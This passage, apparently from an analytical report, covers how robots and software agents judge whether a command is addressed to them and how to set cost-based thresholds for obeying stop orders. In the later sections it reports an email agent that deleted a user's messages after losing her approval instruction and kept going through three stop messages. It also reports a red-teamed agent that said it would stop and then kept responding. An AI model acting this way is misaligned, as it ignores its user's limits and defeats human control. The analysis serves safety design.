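A physical robot has to work out from its own camera where a speaker is directing their words. *To Whom are You Talking?* (Mazzola, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to estimate whether the speaker is addressing the robot, someone to the left or someone to the right. The network doesn't use the words, only pictures of the speaker's face and the positions of 18 points on their body, taken from ten frames that cover 0.8 seconds.

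The training data came from the Vernissage Corpus, ten conversations in which two people talked with a small robot and with each other about paintings on the walls. In tests on people it hadn't seen, the network reached an F1 score of about 75 percent. F1 combines the share of the network's answers for a given position that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score was 74 percent after the first 0.8 seconds and almost 80 percent for utterances longer than 2.4 seconds.

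The paintings caused some of the errors, because a visitor could look at a picture on the right while talking to the robot, and the turned head then suggested the wrong addressee. Posture was a useful check on head direction. A version of the network given only posture recognised 75 percent of the stretches of speech addressed to the robot, compared with 63 percent for a version given only faces.

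In *Real-time Addressee Estimation*, Mazzola, Rea and Sciutti (2023) then put the network on iCub, a humanoid robot, and had six volunteers talk to it in pairs. It did about as well live as it had on the recordings, with an F1 score of 76 percent for single 0.8-second stretches. The score was 82 percent for an addressee on the left and 76 percent for one on the right, but only 72 percent for the robot itself, which is the most important case for a robot to get right. A programmer had to select the speaker and start the network at the beginning of each utterance.

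In *A Multi-modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-party Conversation*, Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025) improved the network's accuracy while cutting its parameters from about 92 million to under 700,000. They also built a version that shows how much weight it gives to the face and to the posture at each moment, which a developer could use to see whether a mistake came from a turned head.

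These systems choose between three positions, which is enough for a robot and two people. In the warehouse, robot 4 could have six other robots on its left. If robot 4 learned that the supervisor was addressing something on that side, it would know that it could carry on, but the six still wouldn't know which of them should go.

### Knowing everybody's role

People often pick out a listener by role, as in "Cleaner, there's a spill in aisle 3". An agent that has only the listeners' names can't use this cue. Jin and colleagues tested how much a language model benefits from being told how the people in a conversation are related. They gave four models television scripts up to a given line and had them list that line's addressees. In some runs, they also gave the models the characters' relative ranks or their exact relationships, such as parent and child.

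On the Chinese scripts, GPT-5 mini's share of completely correct lists rose from 73.2 to 79.5 percent when it was given the relationships. The other three models gained less. On lines that referred to the addressee by role, the relationships improved results by seven or eight percentage points for three of the four models. On the English scripts, GPT-5 mini barely changed, while Llama 3.1, the smallest model, improved from 64.2 to 72.4 percent. Scripted drama about families and offices differs greatly from warehouse work, but the result suggests that each agent should have a current list of what the others do and whom they work for.

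A second test was closer to a fleet's problem because a model took on one character at a time and answered whether that character could plausibly speak next. On the Chinese scripts, GPT-5 mini answered yes for 81 percent of the characters who spoke next, but also for 70 percent of the others. Relationship information improved these figures to 85 and 66 percent. On the English scripts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered yes for more than 99 percent of both groups.

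Several people can plausibly speak next, so answering yes in this test is a weaker claim than saying you are the addressee. Still, the test shows what can happen when each agent judges only its own case. Twelve robots running the same model could each find it plausible that the supervisor means them, and all go for the same parcel.

### Stop orders are missing from the research

None of these studies reports stop orders separately, and perhaps no published study of addressee detection does. TEIDAN's speakers discuss capital cities and desert islands, Vernissage is about paintings, and LOOKAWAY's turn categories don't include stop orders.

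The closest example is a single robot arm that handles stop commands differently from others. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes how the word "STOP" halts the arm until the user says "OKAY". Any other command reaches the arm's planning software only if the speaker ends it with "execute". Three people tried 30 commands each, and the system picked up "STOP" reliably in every trial. Like the proposal, this design makes it easier to stop a robot than to start one, but the trials didn't test whether the robot could tell when a "STOP" wasn't meant for it.

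Results from ordinary conversation may not carry over to stop orders. A shouted "Stop!" has almost no wording to interpret and can be over before the iCub network has finished its first 0.8 seconds of video, in which time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.2 metres. The person shouting may also be looking at the colleague in danger instead of the robot. But the situation may be more informative than usual. A robot that is rolling towards somebody's foot has good reason to think the shout is for it, unlike one that is already parked.

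### Why a yes or no isn't enough

The systems in these studies mostly output a decision, such as whether to respond or which person is being addressed. The proposal requires a probability to compare with its two thresholds. Suppose robot 4's software reports only "not me" whenever the probability that a command addresses it is below 50 percent. The robot then can't distinguish a 30 percent chance, at which it should halt for a stop order, from a 1 percent chance, at which it can safely carry on.

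The probability also has to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the agent is the addressee. Of the commands to which robot 4 assigns a probability of 30 percent, about 30 in 100 should be addressed to it. In symbols, P(addressed | estimate = p) = p.

On LOOKAWAY's ambiguous turns, the speaker faced the agent 160 times and was addressing it in 100 of them. A calibrated agent relying only on which way the speaker faced would put the probability that it was being addressed at 62.5 percent when the speaker faced it and 37.5 percent when the speaker faced the other person. If it obeyed stop orders whenever that probability was above 20 percent, it would halt in both cases. An agent that assumed speakers always address whoever they face would carry on in the second case, and would be wrong more than a third of the time.

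Calibration also depends on how many agents are listening. Suppose a detector recognises 75 percent of the commands meant for its robot and wrongly accepts 20 percent of the others. If the robot is the addressee of half the commands it hears, a yes from the detector means a 79 percent chance that the command is for it:

0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79

In a fleet of twelve where each command is for one robot, the robot is the addressee only one time in twelve. The same yes then means a 25 percent chance:

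0.75 × 1/12 / (0.75 × 1/12 + 0.20 × 11/12) ≈ 0.25

A detector that seems reliable in a laboratory with one robot and two people could therefore cause many false acceptances on a busy floor, even if it works as well as before.

A language model's percentage estimates may not be calibrated, and none of these studies tested whether they were. The iCub network scores each position, but its designers tested how often its answers were right, not whether the scores matched actual frequencies. An operator could test calibration by collecting commands whose addressees are known and grouping them by the agent's estimate. If the agent was the addressee of only 70 percent of the commands it had scored at 90 percent, the software should treat a score of 90 as 70.

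Even people can't always tell who is being addressed. In a study of address by Mori and colleagues, three annotators labelled 3,078 turns from TEIDAN's Japanese conversations. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one exchange, C asks what the group was going to do in Tokyo, and B asks whether there was a plan at all. A looks at C and says "Shopping", which answers both questions. Two annotators chose C as the addressee and one chose everyone.

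The annotators were especially inconsistent about turns open to "whoever" wanted to respond. When one annotator chose the "whoever" label, another was about 17 times as likely to choose "everyone" as to agree. A robot that confused the two would treat an order meant for any one robot as an order to all of them.

Mori and colleagues concluded that address may be a matter of degree. They used the three annotators' choices to estimate how strongly each turn addressed each listener, from 0 to 1. These levels predicted who would speak next, and how much listeners looked at the speaker, better than yes-or-no labels did. A level of 0.5 means that the speaker partly addressed a listener, which is different from a 50 percent probability that the speaker addressed them. Robot 4 either fetches a parcel or doesn't, so for a command it needs the probability that the speaker intends it to act.

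The probabilities across a fleet should also add up to the expected number of addressees. "Take that to bay 4" is meant for at most one robot, so with no cues, each of the twelve robots should put its chance of being addressed at about 8 percent. A bare "Stop!" can be meant for everybody. If the supervisor means the whole floor one time in five and a single robot otherwise, each robot's chance is 0.2 + 0.8/12, or about 27 percent. Without cues, a robot would therefore have more reason to obey the stop order, even if it used the same threshold for both commands.

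## Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

A robot that estimates a 27 percent chance that "Stop!" is addressed to it still has to decide whether that is high enough to obey. The answer depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Stopping needlessly makes a parcel late, while wrongly continuing may break somebody's foot.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a command addresses the agent, F the cost of a false acceptance, and M the cost of a missed command. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

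| | The command addresses the agent (probability p) | The command addresses another agent (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | F |
| Ignore | M | 0 |

On average, obeying costs (1 − p)F and ignoring costs pM. The agent should obey when obeying is cheaper:

(1 − p)F < pM

F < p(F + M)

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is therefore F / (F + M). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same rule for any choice between two classes and pointed out that acting on the less probable class can be right. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a robot may be right to halt when there is only a 27 percent chance that the command addresses it.

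Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. A designer only needs to judge roughly how many late deliveries are worth accepting to avoid one broken foot, without putting a price on the injury.

Correct decisions also have costs, since a robot that rightly halts still delivers its parcel late. F and M should therefore be differences. M is how much worse it is to ignore a command than to obey it when the command is for the agent. If halting costs 1 and running over a foot costs 501, M is 500. A designer who counts the late delivery only when the robot halts by mistake makes M too large, and so sets the threshold too low. This matters little unless halting has a high cost. Elkan found the same mistake in the cost table of a well-known set of loan data, which listed a cost to the bank for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a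 bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way.

### Twelve robots and two commands

The costs in this table are illustrative and measured in late deliveries. Suppose the supervisor means exactly one of the 12 robots each time and gives no clue which. Each robot then has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 0.083, of being the one addressed.

| Command | F | M | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
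| "Stop!" | 1 (a late delivery) | 500 (an injured foot) | 1/501 ≈ 0.002 | Every robot halts |
| "Take that to bay 4" | 20 (an abandoned job and a blocked aisle) | 1 (the parcel waits until the supervisor repeats the order) | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 | No robot moves |

The fleet totals support the same conclusion. If all twelve robots halt, the eleven needless halts cost 11, whereas if none halts, the cost is 500. If all twelve go for the parcel, the eleven wrong trips cost 220, whereas if none goes, the cost is 1. Sending one robot at random would cost about 19 on average, because eleven times in twelve the wrong robot leaves its job and the right one stays put.

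These results match the proposal, but the case for halting needs the lopsided costs, while the low probability is nearly enough by itself to justify ignoring the action order when there are no cues. A robot with a 1 in 12 chance of being meant should halt whenever M is more than eleven times F, so every robot would still stop if the injury were as bad as 12 late deliveries instead of 500. It should ignore the parcel order whenever F is more than one eleventh of M, so no robot should move even if a wasted trip did only a tenth as much harm as a waiting parcel.

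That helps the alternative of using one threshold for every command. If the supervisor sometimes means the whole floor, so that a robot's chance of being addressed is 27 percent for "Stop!" and 8 percent for the parcel command, a single threshold of 15 percent gets both right. It fails once cues shift these probabilities. Robot 4 would drive off for the parcel if its probability rose to 30 percent because the supervisor's head pointed roughly its way. If the supervisor faced away from Robot 9, lowering its probability for "Stop!" to 10 percent, the robot would keep rolling.

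Under the illustrative costs, weak cues don't change either decision. In the fleet of twelve, a yes from the imperfect detector described earlier means a 25 percent chance that the command is for the robot, and a no means about 3 percent. Both figures are above the 0.2 percent threshold for "Stop!" and below the 95 percent threshold for the parcel order, so the robot halts for the first and ignores the second whatever the detector reports.

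To justify fetching the parcel, a robot would need evidence about 220 times as likely when it is the addressee as when it isn't (the 20 to 1 ratio of error costs times the 11 to 1 odds against its being the addressee). A yes from the detector is less than four times as likely. A name could be strong enough evidence if the speech recogniser rarely confuses names, but a glance could not. Robot 4 could keep going after a "Stop!" if it had evidence about 45 times as likely when the order is for somebody else as when it is for robot 4. Clearly hearing "Robot 7" just before "Stop!" might be enough.

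Because the same reading means less in a larger fleet, a designer also has to convert a detector's percentages before comparing them with a threshold. Elkan gives a formula for this conversion that doesn't require retraining, provided that both the commands meant for the agent and those meant for others look the same as before. A reading of 95 percent from a laboratory where half of the commands were for the robot becomes 63 percent in the fleet of twelve, well below the threshold for the parcel order.

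### When a low threshold for stopping fails

The case for halting weakens as the fleet grows. If the command is meant for one of n agents and all are equally likely, each agent's chance of being the one addressed is 1/n, which exceeds the threshold of 1/501 only when n is below 501. With 600 robots, carrying on is better, because halting them all would cause 599 needless late deliveries to prevent a harm as bad as 500 late deliveries.

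A building with 600 robots rarely has 600 plausible candidates, though. Robots in another hall can't be about to hit the colleague whose foot is in danger, and a robot that can establish it is in another hall should lower its estimate that it is being addressed almost to zero. The remaining dozen can then each put their chance at about 1 in 12. Software agents can't use distance to rule themselves out. If a manager types "stop" into a channel that reaches 10,000 agents and means one of them, each has a 0.0001 chance of being the one addressed, and should halt only if missing the command would do more than 9,999 times the harm of a needless halt.

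The asymmetry also depends on a mistaken halt being less harmful than wrongly carrying on. If the two are equally harmful, F equals M and the threshold is 0.5, however large the harm. If a mistaken halt is worse, the threshold for a stop order rises above 0.5, the opposite of what the proposal recommends. Halting can harm even the machine itself. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) is about predicting whether a humanoid robot can stop safely from its current state.

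A threshold of 0.002 is also hard to apply, because few detectors can tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.3 percent one. A tester would need thousands of commands that the agent scores at 0.2 percent to check that 1 in 500 of them is addressed to it. Elkan notes that one common family of classifiers produces probabilities that are too extreme but ranks cases in roughly the right order, and recommends finding the threshold for it by trial. For stop orders, a designer could avoid estimating such small probabilities by having the agent halt unless it has a specific reason not to, such as hearing another robot's name or already being parked.

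The formula treats each agent's decision as separate from the others'. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes independent decisions, in which the cost of each yes doesn't depend on the number of candidates, from decisions in which only a fixed number of candidates can get a yes. Halting is roughly independent, since one robot's halt doesn't make another's unnecessary or less effective, though enough halted robots would block the aisles. Taking the parcel is a decision of the second kind because only one robot can do it.

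Choosing one agent requires comparing the candidates, as smart speakers already do. *End-to-end Alexa Device Arbitration* (Barber, Fan and Zhang, 2021) deals with homes where several devices detect the same wake word, the name that activates them. Each device turns what it heard into a short numerical summary, and the system combines the summaries to work out which device was closest to the person speaking. Robots that pooled their estimates in this way could agree on the most likely addressee. They would still need the threshold, because if that robot has only a 30 percent chance of being the right one, sending it costs 14.7 on average, while sending nobody costs 1.

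### From one agent to the fleet

An error rate that looks small for one robot can be large for a fleet. Suppose each bystander agent wrongly accepts 2 percent of the action orders it hears. When the supervisor sends robot 7 to bay 4, the chance that all eleven others correctly stay put is 0.98 multiplied by itself eleven times:

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

So at least one wrong robot moves about one time in five. Suppose also that each robot misses 1 percent of the stop orders meant for it. After "Everybody stop", the chance that at least one of the twelve keeps going is:

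1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

| Robots in the fleet | At least one bystander acts on an order for one robot | At least one robot fails to stop when all should |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 11% |
| 50 | 63% | 39% |
| 100 | 86% | 63% |

If the chance that any of twelve robots misses a stop order had to stay at 1 percent, each robot could miss only about one such order in 1,200. Lowering the threshold for stop orders reduces misses but causes more needless halts.

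Some current models have error rates below these figures, and others have rates above them. Al-Ratrout and colleagues found error rates of 0.5 percent for Qwen and 1.4 percent for Mistral on LOOKAWAY's clear turns. At those rates, at least one of eleven bystander agents would act on an order addressed to someone else 5 percent of the time with Qwen and 14 percent with Mistral. With Nemotron, an average of nearly seven of the eleven would act on each such order.

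### Why copies of one model may err together

Multiplying the chances assumes the errors are independent, meaning that knowing robot 3 made a mistake doesn't help you predict whether robot 4 did. That is unlikely for twelve robots that run the same software and hear the same shout. If an odd turn of phrase confuses one, it probably confuses the rest.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the assumption that agents fail independently, using pairs of language-model agents in which one handed work to the other, over 18,000 missions scored by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of one Mistral model, both failed on 36.3 percent of missions, compared with the 14.6 percent that independence would predict. Both failed on 90 percent of the missions where either did. A handoff can pass one agent's mistake to the next, but copies that never saw each other's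 output also failed together more often than independence would predict.

Correlation doesn't simply make a fleet worse. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes shared failure with one number, ρ, the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 when they err independently and close to 1 when they nearly always err together. One simple way to produce a given ρ is to have all the robots share a single outcome with probability ρ and err independently the rest of the time. With the same 2 percent and 1 percent error rates, the results for twelve robots are:

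| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of eleven bystanders acts | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| All eleven bystanders act | Practically never | 1% | 2% |
| At least one of twelve fails to stop | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| All twelve fail to stop | Practically never | 0.5% | 1% |

The average number of errors per command is the same in every column, but the errors cluster differently. A fleet of twelve identical robots can go a long time without an error and then all ignore the same stop order. That is worse than occasional errors by single robots if the harm grows faster than the number of robots involved, or if the operator was counting on some robots to notice the others' mistakes.

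Using different models helps somewhat. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, replacing one copy with a different model made failures less correlated, but choosing that model from a different company brought no clear further gain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different designs and makers. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

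Having several models vote doesn't avoid this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time and could outvote those that were right.

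Conventional classifiers, like language models, can make mistakes on the same cases. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two classifiers that sorted cases by urgency were each wrong about a fifth of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4 percent of cases, compared with the 3.8 percent expected if their errors were independent.

LOOKAWAY is closer to a shouted command on a warehouse floor than quizzes and sorting tasks are. When the speaker faced the wrong listener, Qwen followed the misleading direction on 109 of the 120 ambiguous turns and Mistral on 106, so the two must have made the same mistake on at least 95. Different companies built those models, but both received the same line of text about where the speaker was facing.

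Noise can also be a shared cause of errors. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a detector for speech addressed to a device. Its false triggers rose from 2.1 to 7.8 percent when a television was on, and the most common cause was one character asking another a question. Every device in the room picks up the same dialogue, as the glasses at Meta's conference all picked up the chef's voice.

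A safeguard against shared errors therefore has to fail for different reasons than the system it backs up. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis for a robot that works with patients, rates an unrecognised request to stop as a high risk. It calls for separate stop channels by voice, screen and manual control, with at least one independent of the screen's software. A second microphone feeding the same speech model would add much less protection than a button.

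### Voice assistants that accept a bare "stop"

Voice assistants are the closest thing to a large-scale trial of different rules for different commands. They normally ignore speech that doesn't begin with a wake word, which is a form of mention gating. In May 2019, Google made an exception that let people silence a ringing alarm or timer by saying only "stop", according to Android Police's *you can finally just say stop to silence your google home* (2019).

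According to Google's *Set & manage alarms*, the device listens for "stop" without "Hey Google" only while an alarm or timer is going off. "Snooze" still needs "Hey Google", and so does "pause timer", although pausing is a way of stopping. This narrow exception may hardly need the proposed lower threshold, because a ringing device is the obvious thing for somebody to be shouting at, and so the ringing already raises p a great deal.

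Error rates help explain why designers limit the exception. microWakeWord, an open-source wake-word detector for small devices, has a model that detects "stop". At its default setting, the model falsely detected the word about once an hour in test recordings, compared with at most 0.2 times an hour for the project's other wake words. Its release notes warn against leaving it on all the time. At one false detection an hour, the chance of one occurring while a timer rings for 30 seconds is under 1 percent. Home Assistant's *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) describes a speaker that activates "stop" only while a timer rings or a long announcement plays. The Amazon Echo's detector also picks up "Stop" so that people can interrupt a request in progress, according to *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020).

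ESPHome's *Micro Wake Word* documentation describes wake-word detection software that gives each word its own probability cutoff. Raising the cutoff reduces false acceptances but causes more missed commands. However, the cutoff only helps decide whether somebody said the word, not whom they meant. Those two questions are nearly the same when a single alarm is ringing in the room, but not when there are twelve robots.

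Liu, Abhyankar and colleagues at Amazon used information about the situation to improve the detector's estimate instead of moving the threshold. In *Metadata-Aware End-to-End Keyword Spotting*, they gave a wake-word detector an input showing whether its own device was playing music or an alarm. While something was playing, the best version missed 14.63 percent fewer wake words than a detector without that input, at the same rate of false detections. When nothing was playing, it did no better. A robot's detector could likewise use inputs showing whether the robot is moving and whether a person is in its path.

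Some designs use the same threshold for every command. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that assembles a puzzle and obeys the Korean words for "start", "stop" and "retry" only if the speech recogniser's confidence is above 0.9. If that confidence were a probability, the threshold would imply that a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a missed command. That might be true of "start", but it's hard to see how it could be true of an emergency stop for an arm that is putting blocks together. With this threshold, the arm would ignore a "stop" heard with 85 percent confidence.

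### Command type as a stand-in for cost

No published study seems to have measured F and M for a range of commands to a fleet, so comparing the proposal with the harm-weighing rival requires examples. The costs below are again illustrative and use the same scale as before. In each row, an agent has a 1 in 12 chance of being the addressee.

| Command | Type | F | M | Threshold | Proposal | Harm-weighing rule |
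|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop!" to moving robots | Stop | 1 | 500 | 0.002 | Obey | Obey |
| "Take that to bay 4" | Action | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | Ignore | Ignore |
| "Resume" after an emergency halt | Action | 500 | 1 | 0.998 | Ignore | Ignore |
| "Stop the cooling pump" | Stop | 200 | 20 | 0.91 | Obey | Ignore |
| "Don't brake" to vehicles in a convoy | Stop | 500 | 100 | 0.83 | Obey | Ignore |
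| "Report your status" | Action | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | Ignore | Obey |

Command type works well as a proxy where an agent is moving and stillness is safe, because most halts can be undone in seconds but a collision can't be undone. "Resume" should have the highest threshold in the table, because a bystander agent that accepts it may drive into the person it halted for. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* has a weaker safeguard, because its halt ends when the user says "OKAY", a word people also often say to each other.

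The proxy fails when activity keeps things safe. If twelve controllers each run a pump and all obey a "Stop the cooling pump" command meant for one of them, eleven machines that needed cooling begin to overheat. "Don't brake" is grammatically a stop order because it forbids an activity, but it keeps a vehicle moving. The proxy fails in the opposite way for a status request, which is an action order. Obeying it by mistake produces at worst eleven unwanted messages, while ignoring it leaves the supervisor without a reply.

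Reversibility is a better guide than type in those cases, but a reversible mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. A robot that halts for ten seconds loses almost nothing. If it halts at the start of an unattended night shift and nobody tells it to resume, it misses a night's deliveries. F therefore depends on how long the mistake would last, which depends on how soon somebody would notice it.

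In theory, then, the harm-weighing rule is never worse than the proposal, because it uses the costs themselves instead of a proxy. But the agent has to estimate those costs, and it may lack the information to do so well. Suppose robot 4 hasn't seen the colleague's foot. It sees a clear aisle, puts M at 10 instead of 500 and gets a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.091. Its chance of being the addressee is 0.083, which is below the threshold, so it keeps rolling. Its arithmetic is correct, but it should have stopped. Stop orders exist for exactly this situation, where a person has noticed something the machine has not.

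The word "Stop!" is evidence about M. People seldom shout it at machines that are doing no harm, so an agent that hears it should raise its estimate of the danger even when its own sensors show none. The proposal does this automatically. It is also fast, whereas a language model weighing outcomes may need longer than the robot takes to reach the foot. And it gives the agent less room to favour its own task. If robot 4 weighed outcomes with M at 500 and a 1 in 12 chance, it would keep moving only if it valued its delivery at more than 45 ordinary ones, but an agent that believes its work is vital could value it that highly.

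The pump and convoy cases show that the speaker can also lack information. Someone who orders a pump to stop may not know what it cools. A shouted order is therefore good evidence of danger the speaker can see, but poor evidence about harm that stopping would cause where the speaker can't see.

People who know the equipment can deal with many such cases in advance. Home Assistant plans to let households mark things such as a front door or shutters as protected, so that the assistant asks for confirmation before a spoken command affects them. This protection depends on the thing at risk, regardless of whether the command starts or stops something. A fleet's designers could keep the proposal as the default and attach exceptions in the same way, with a high threshold for stopping pumps, ventilation and brakes, and a low one for lamps and status reports. The agent could then look up an estimate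 of the harm an error would cause, which someone had made without time pressure, and would have to make its own estimate only when a command concerned something not on the list.

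## Recognising a stop order and checking who gave it

A low threshold for stop orders only helps if the agent can recognise one. Suppose the supervisor shouts "Leave it!" and robot 4 estimates a 30 percent probability that the shout is meant for it. The robot halts if its software classifies the words as a stop order. If the software classifies them as an order to leave a parcel somewhere, the robot keeps rolling, because an action order requires a probability of 95 percent. Even when the software classifies the order correctly, the robot has to decide whether the person shouting is authorised to stop it.

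### Phrase lists and interpretation

Software can check each message against a fixed list of stop phrases before the language model receives it, or it can pass the message on for the model to infer what the person wants.

A phrase list is faster than waiting for the model to read the message. When an approved sender sends a message containing only a command, OpenClaw handles it at once, without queueing it or calling the model, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*. An ordinary message sent while the agent is working has to wait. By default, it joins the current run (everything the agent does to carry out one request) at the next "model boundary", according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. That is roughly the next time the software calls the model. If the agent has just launched a command that deletes 500 emails, the model may not read "No, not those!"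 until the emails are gone.

A robot has even less time to spare. If a model took two seconds to interpret a shout, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel three metres in the meantime.

The model handles unexpected wording better than a list of phrases does. A designer would not think to list any phrase in "You're deleting the wrong ones", but a current model would probably recognise it as a stop order.

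False alarms depend on how strictly the software matches phrases. OpenClaw requires a stop phrase to be the whole message, so Priya can write "Don't stop until the tests pass" without ending the run. Software that searched for "stop" anywhere in the text would end it. A model can usually tell a stop order from a passing mention too, but it might misread a remark like "I'd stop there if I were you", and a developer can't list in advance which messages it will misread.

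A model can also recognise that it should stop and still carry on. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One agent, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to block incoming messages or halt its own processing. When a model interprets stop orders, its decision to stop therefore has to trigger a control that ends the run.

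### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had been trying it on a small test inbox for weeks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account of what happened when she switched it to her real inbox.

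Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the model's text limit. Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

The agent then began deleting. A comment in one of its commands read "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. Yue, who had only her phone with her, asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and shut the agent down.

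Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent "attempted to delete emails". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. According to Fortune (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford said at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Yue's own post gave no number.

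Yue was writing to one agent, and her last message named it, so the probability that she was addressing it was close to 100 percent. She also clearly had the authority to stop it. The software failed to recognise her messages as stop orders, and neither a lower threshold nor better addressee detection would have fixed that.

OpenClaw already had a list of six stop words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The software compared them with the whole message, ignoring only capitalisation and any spaces at the beginning or end. If Yue's copy used this list, "Stop" by itself would have matched, but none of her three orders would have. Even "Stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark. Yue made each order more explicit than the last, as people do when they seem to be ignored, but the extra words would have kept the last two from matching.

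It isn't clear whether the messages then waited in a queue until the run was over, or whether the model read them and carried on. A designer would deal with the first problem by delivering messages sooner and with the second by changing how the model responds.

The incident is also a reason to keep a phrase list even when the model understands language well. Yue's first safeguard, the instruction to wait for her approval, existed only in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. Compaction doesn't affect a phrase list because the list is part of the program.

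### How the stop phrases changed

Soon after the incident, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added 14 phrases to the original six. They include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which are Yue's second and third orders word for word, as well as "stop agent", "stop current run" and "please stop". The notes on the change don't mention Yue. The only stated reason is to catch emergency stop messages more reliably.

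The change also loosened the matching. The software now removes punctuation from the end of a message, treats curly and straight apostrophes alike, and reduces repeated spaces to one, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" matches. The old tests required the software to reject "stop please". The new ones required it to accept that phrase but still reject "do not do that", the first of Yue's three orders.

On February 25, two days after Willison's post, OpenClaw (2026) published a release that also added that phrase, along with stop words in other languages. It still required the phrase to be the whole message.

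By September 2026 the documented list included "do not do that" and "halt" but no longer included "wait", one of the original six words. There seems to be no published reason for dropping it. The table shows which messages were on the list at each stage.

| Whole message | Original list | After the first code change | September 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Do not do that" | No | No | Yes |
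| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Please do not do that" | No | No | No |
| "Stop stop stop" | No | No | No |
| "Wait" | Yes | Yes | No |

The gaps are hard for a user to predict. Adding "please" to "stop" works, but adding it to "do not do that" doesn't, and a test in a third-party copy of OpenClaw's code requires the software to reject the longer phrase. The turret operator at LaGuardia heard "stop stop stop" over the radio, and it is an obvious thing to type in a panic. GoClaw, another agent program, accepts it. Its default list contains only "STOP", in capitals or not, but repetitions also count, according to GoClaw's *Panic Stop*. Users can add their own phrases, such as "HALT".

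A single word is easier to remember than twenty phrases, if people know about it beforehand. Even Yue, who works on AI alignment, used three different wordings in three minutes. This is only one incident, but it suggests that designers should collect what people type when something goes wrong instead of relying on users to learn the list.

### Pausing before interpreting

The threshold F / (F + M) also applies to recognising a stop order, with F as the cost of ending a run by mistake and M as the cost of missing a real stop order. Suppose that ending the run by mistake wastes ten minutes, while missing a stop order means five hours of restoring email:

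10 / (10 + 300) ≈ 0.03

An agent that is deleting email should therefore stop for any message with more than about a 3 percent chance of being a stop order. "Do not do that" is well above that threshold. Yue's question about what the agent was doing may be above it too, since people often ask that when they don't like what they see.

By the same rule, an agent that is only reading email can risk missing more stop orders. If missing one would waste five minutes of computing and stopping by mistake would still waste ten, the threshold is 10/15, or about 67 percent. A fixed list applies the same standard to both jobs.

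OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" mode, in which any new message ends the current run and starts a new one. In this mode, "Do not do that" would end the deletions even if it weren't on the phrase list, but a message like "Thanks, looks good so far" would end them too.

A designer could make such false alarms much less disruptive by pausing the run instead of ending it. While the agent is doing something hard to undo, the software would pause it whenever a message arrived, and the model would read the message and decide whether to continue. The pause would happen as quickly as a stop triggered by a phrase list, and the model could still interpret unusual wording. If reading each message took five seconds, ten irrelevant messages would delay the run by less than a minute. However, the software can only pause between steps that are safe to separate. Pausing halfway through moving a folder, for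 example, might leave some files in the old place and some in the new one.

The model would still make the final decision, so it could wrongly resume. For messages that do match the phrase list, the software should end the run without waiting for the model's decision.

### Stop phrases in a fleet

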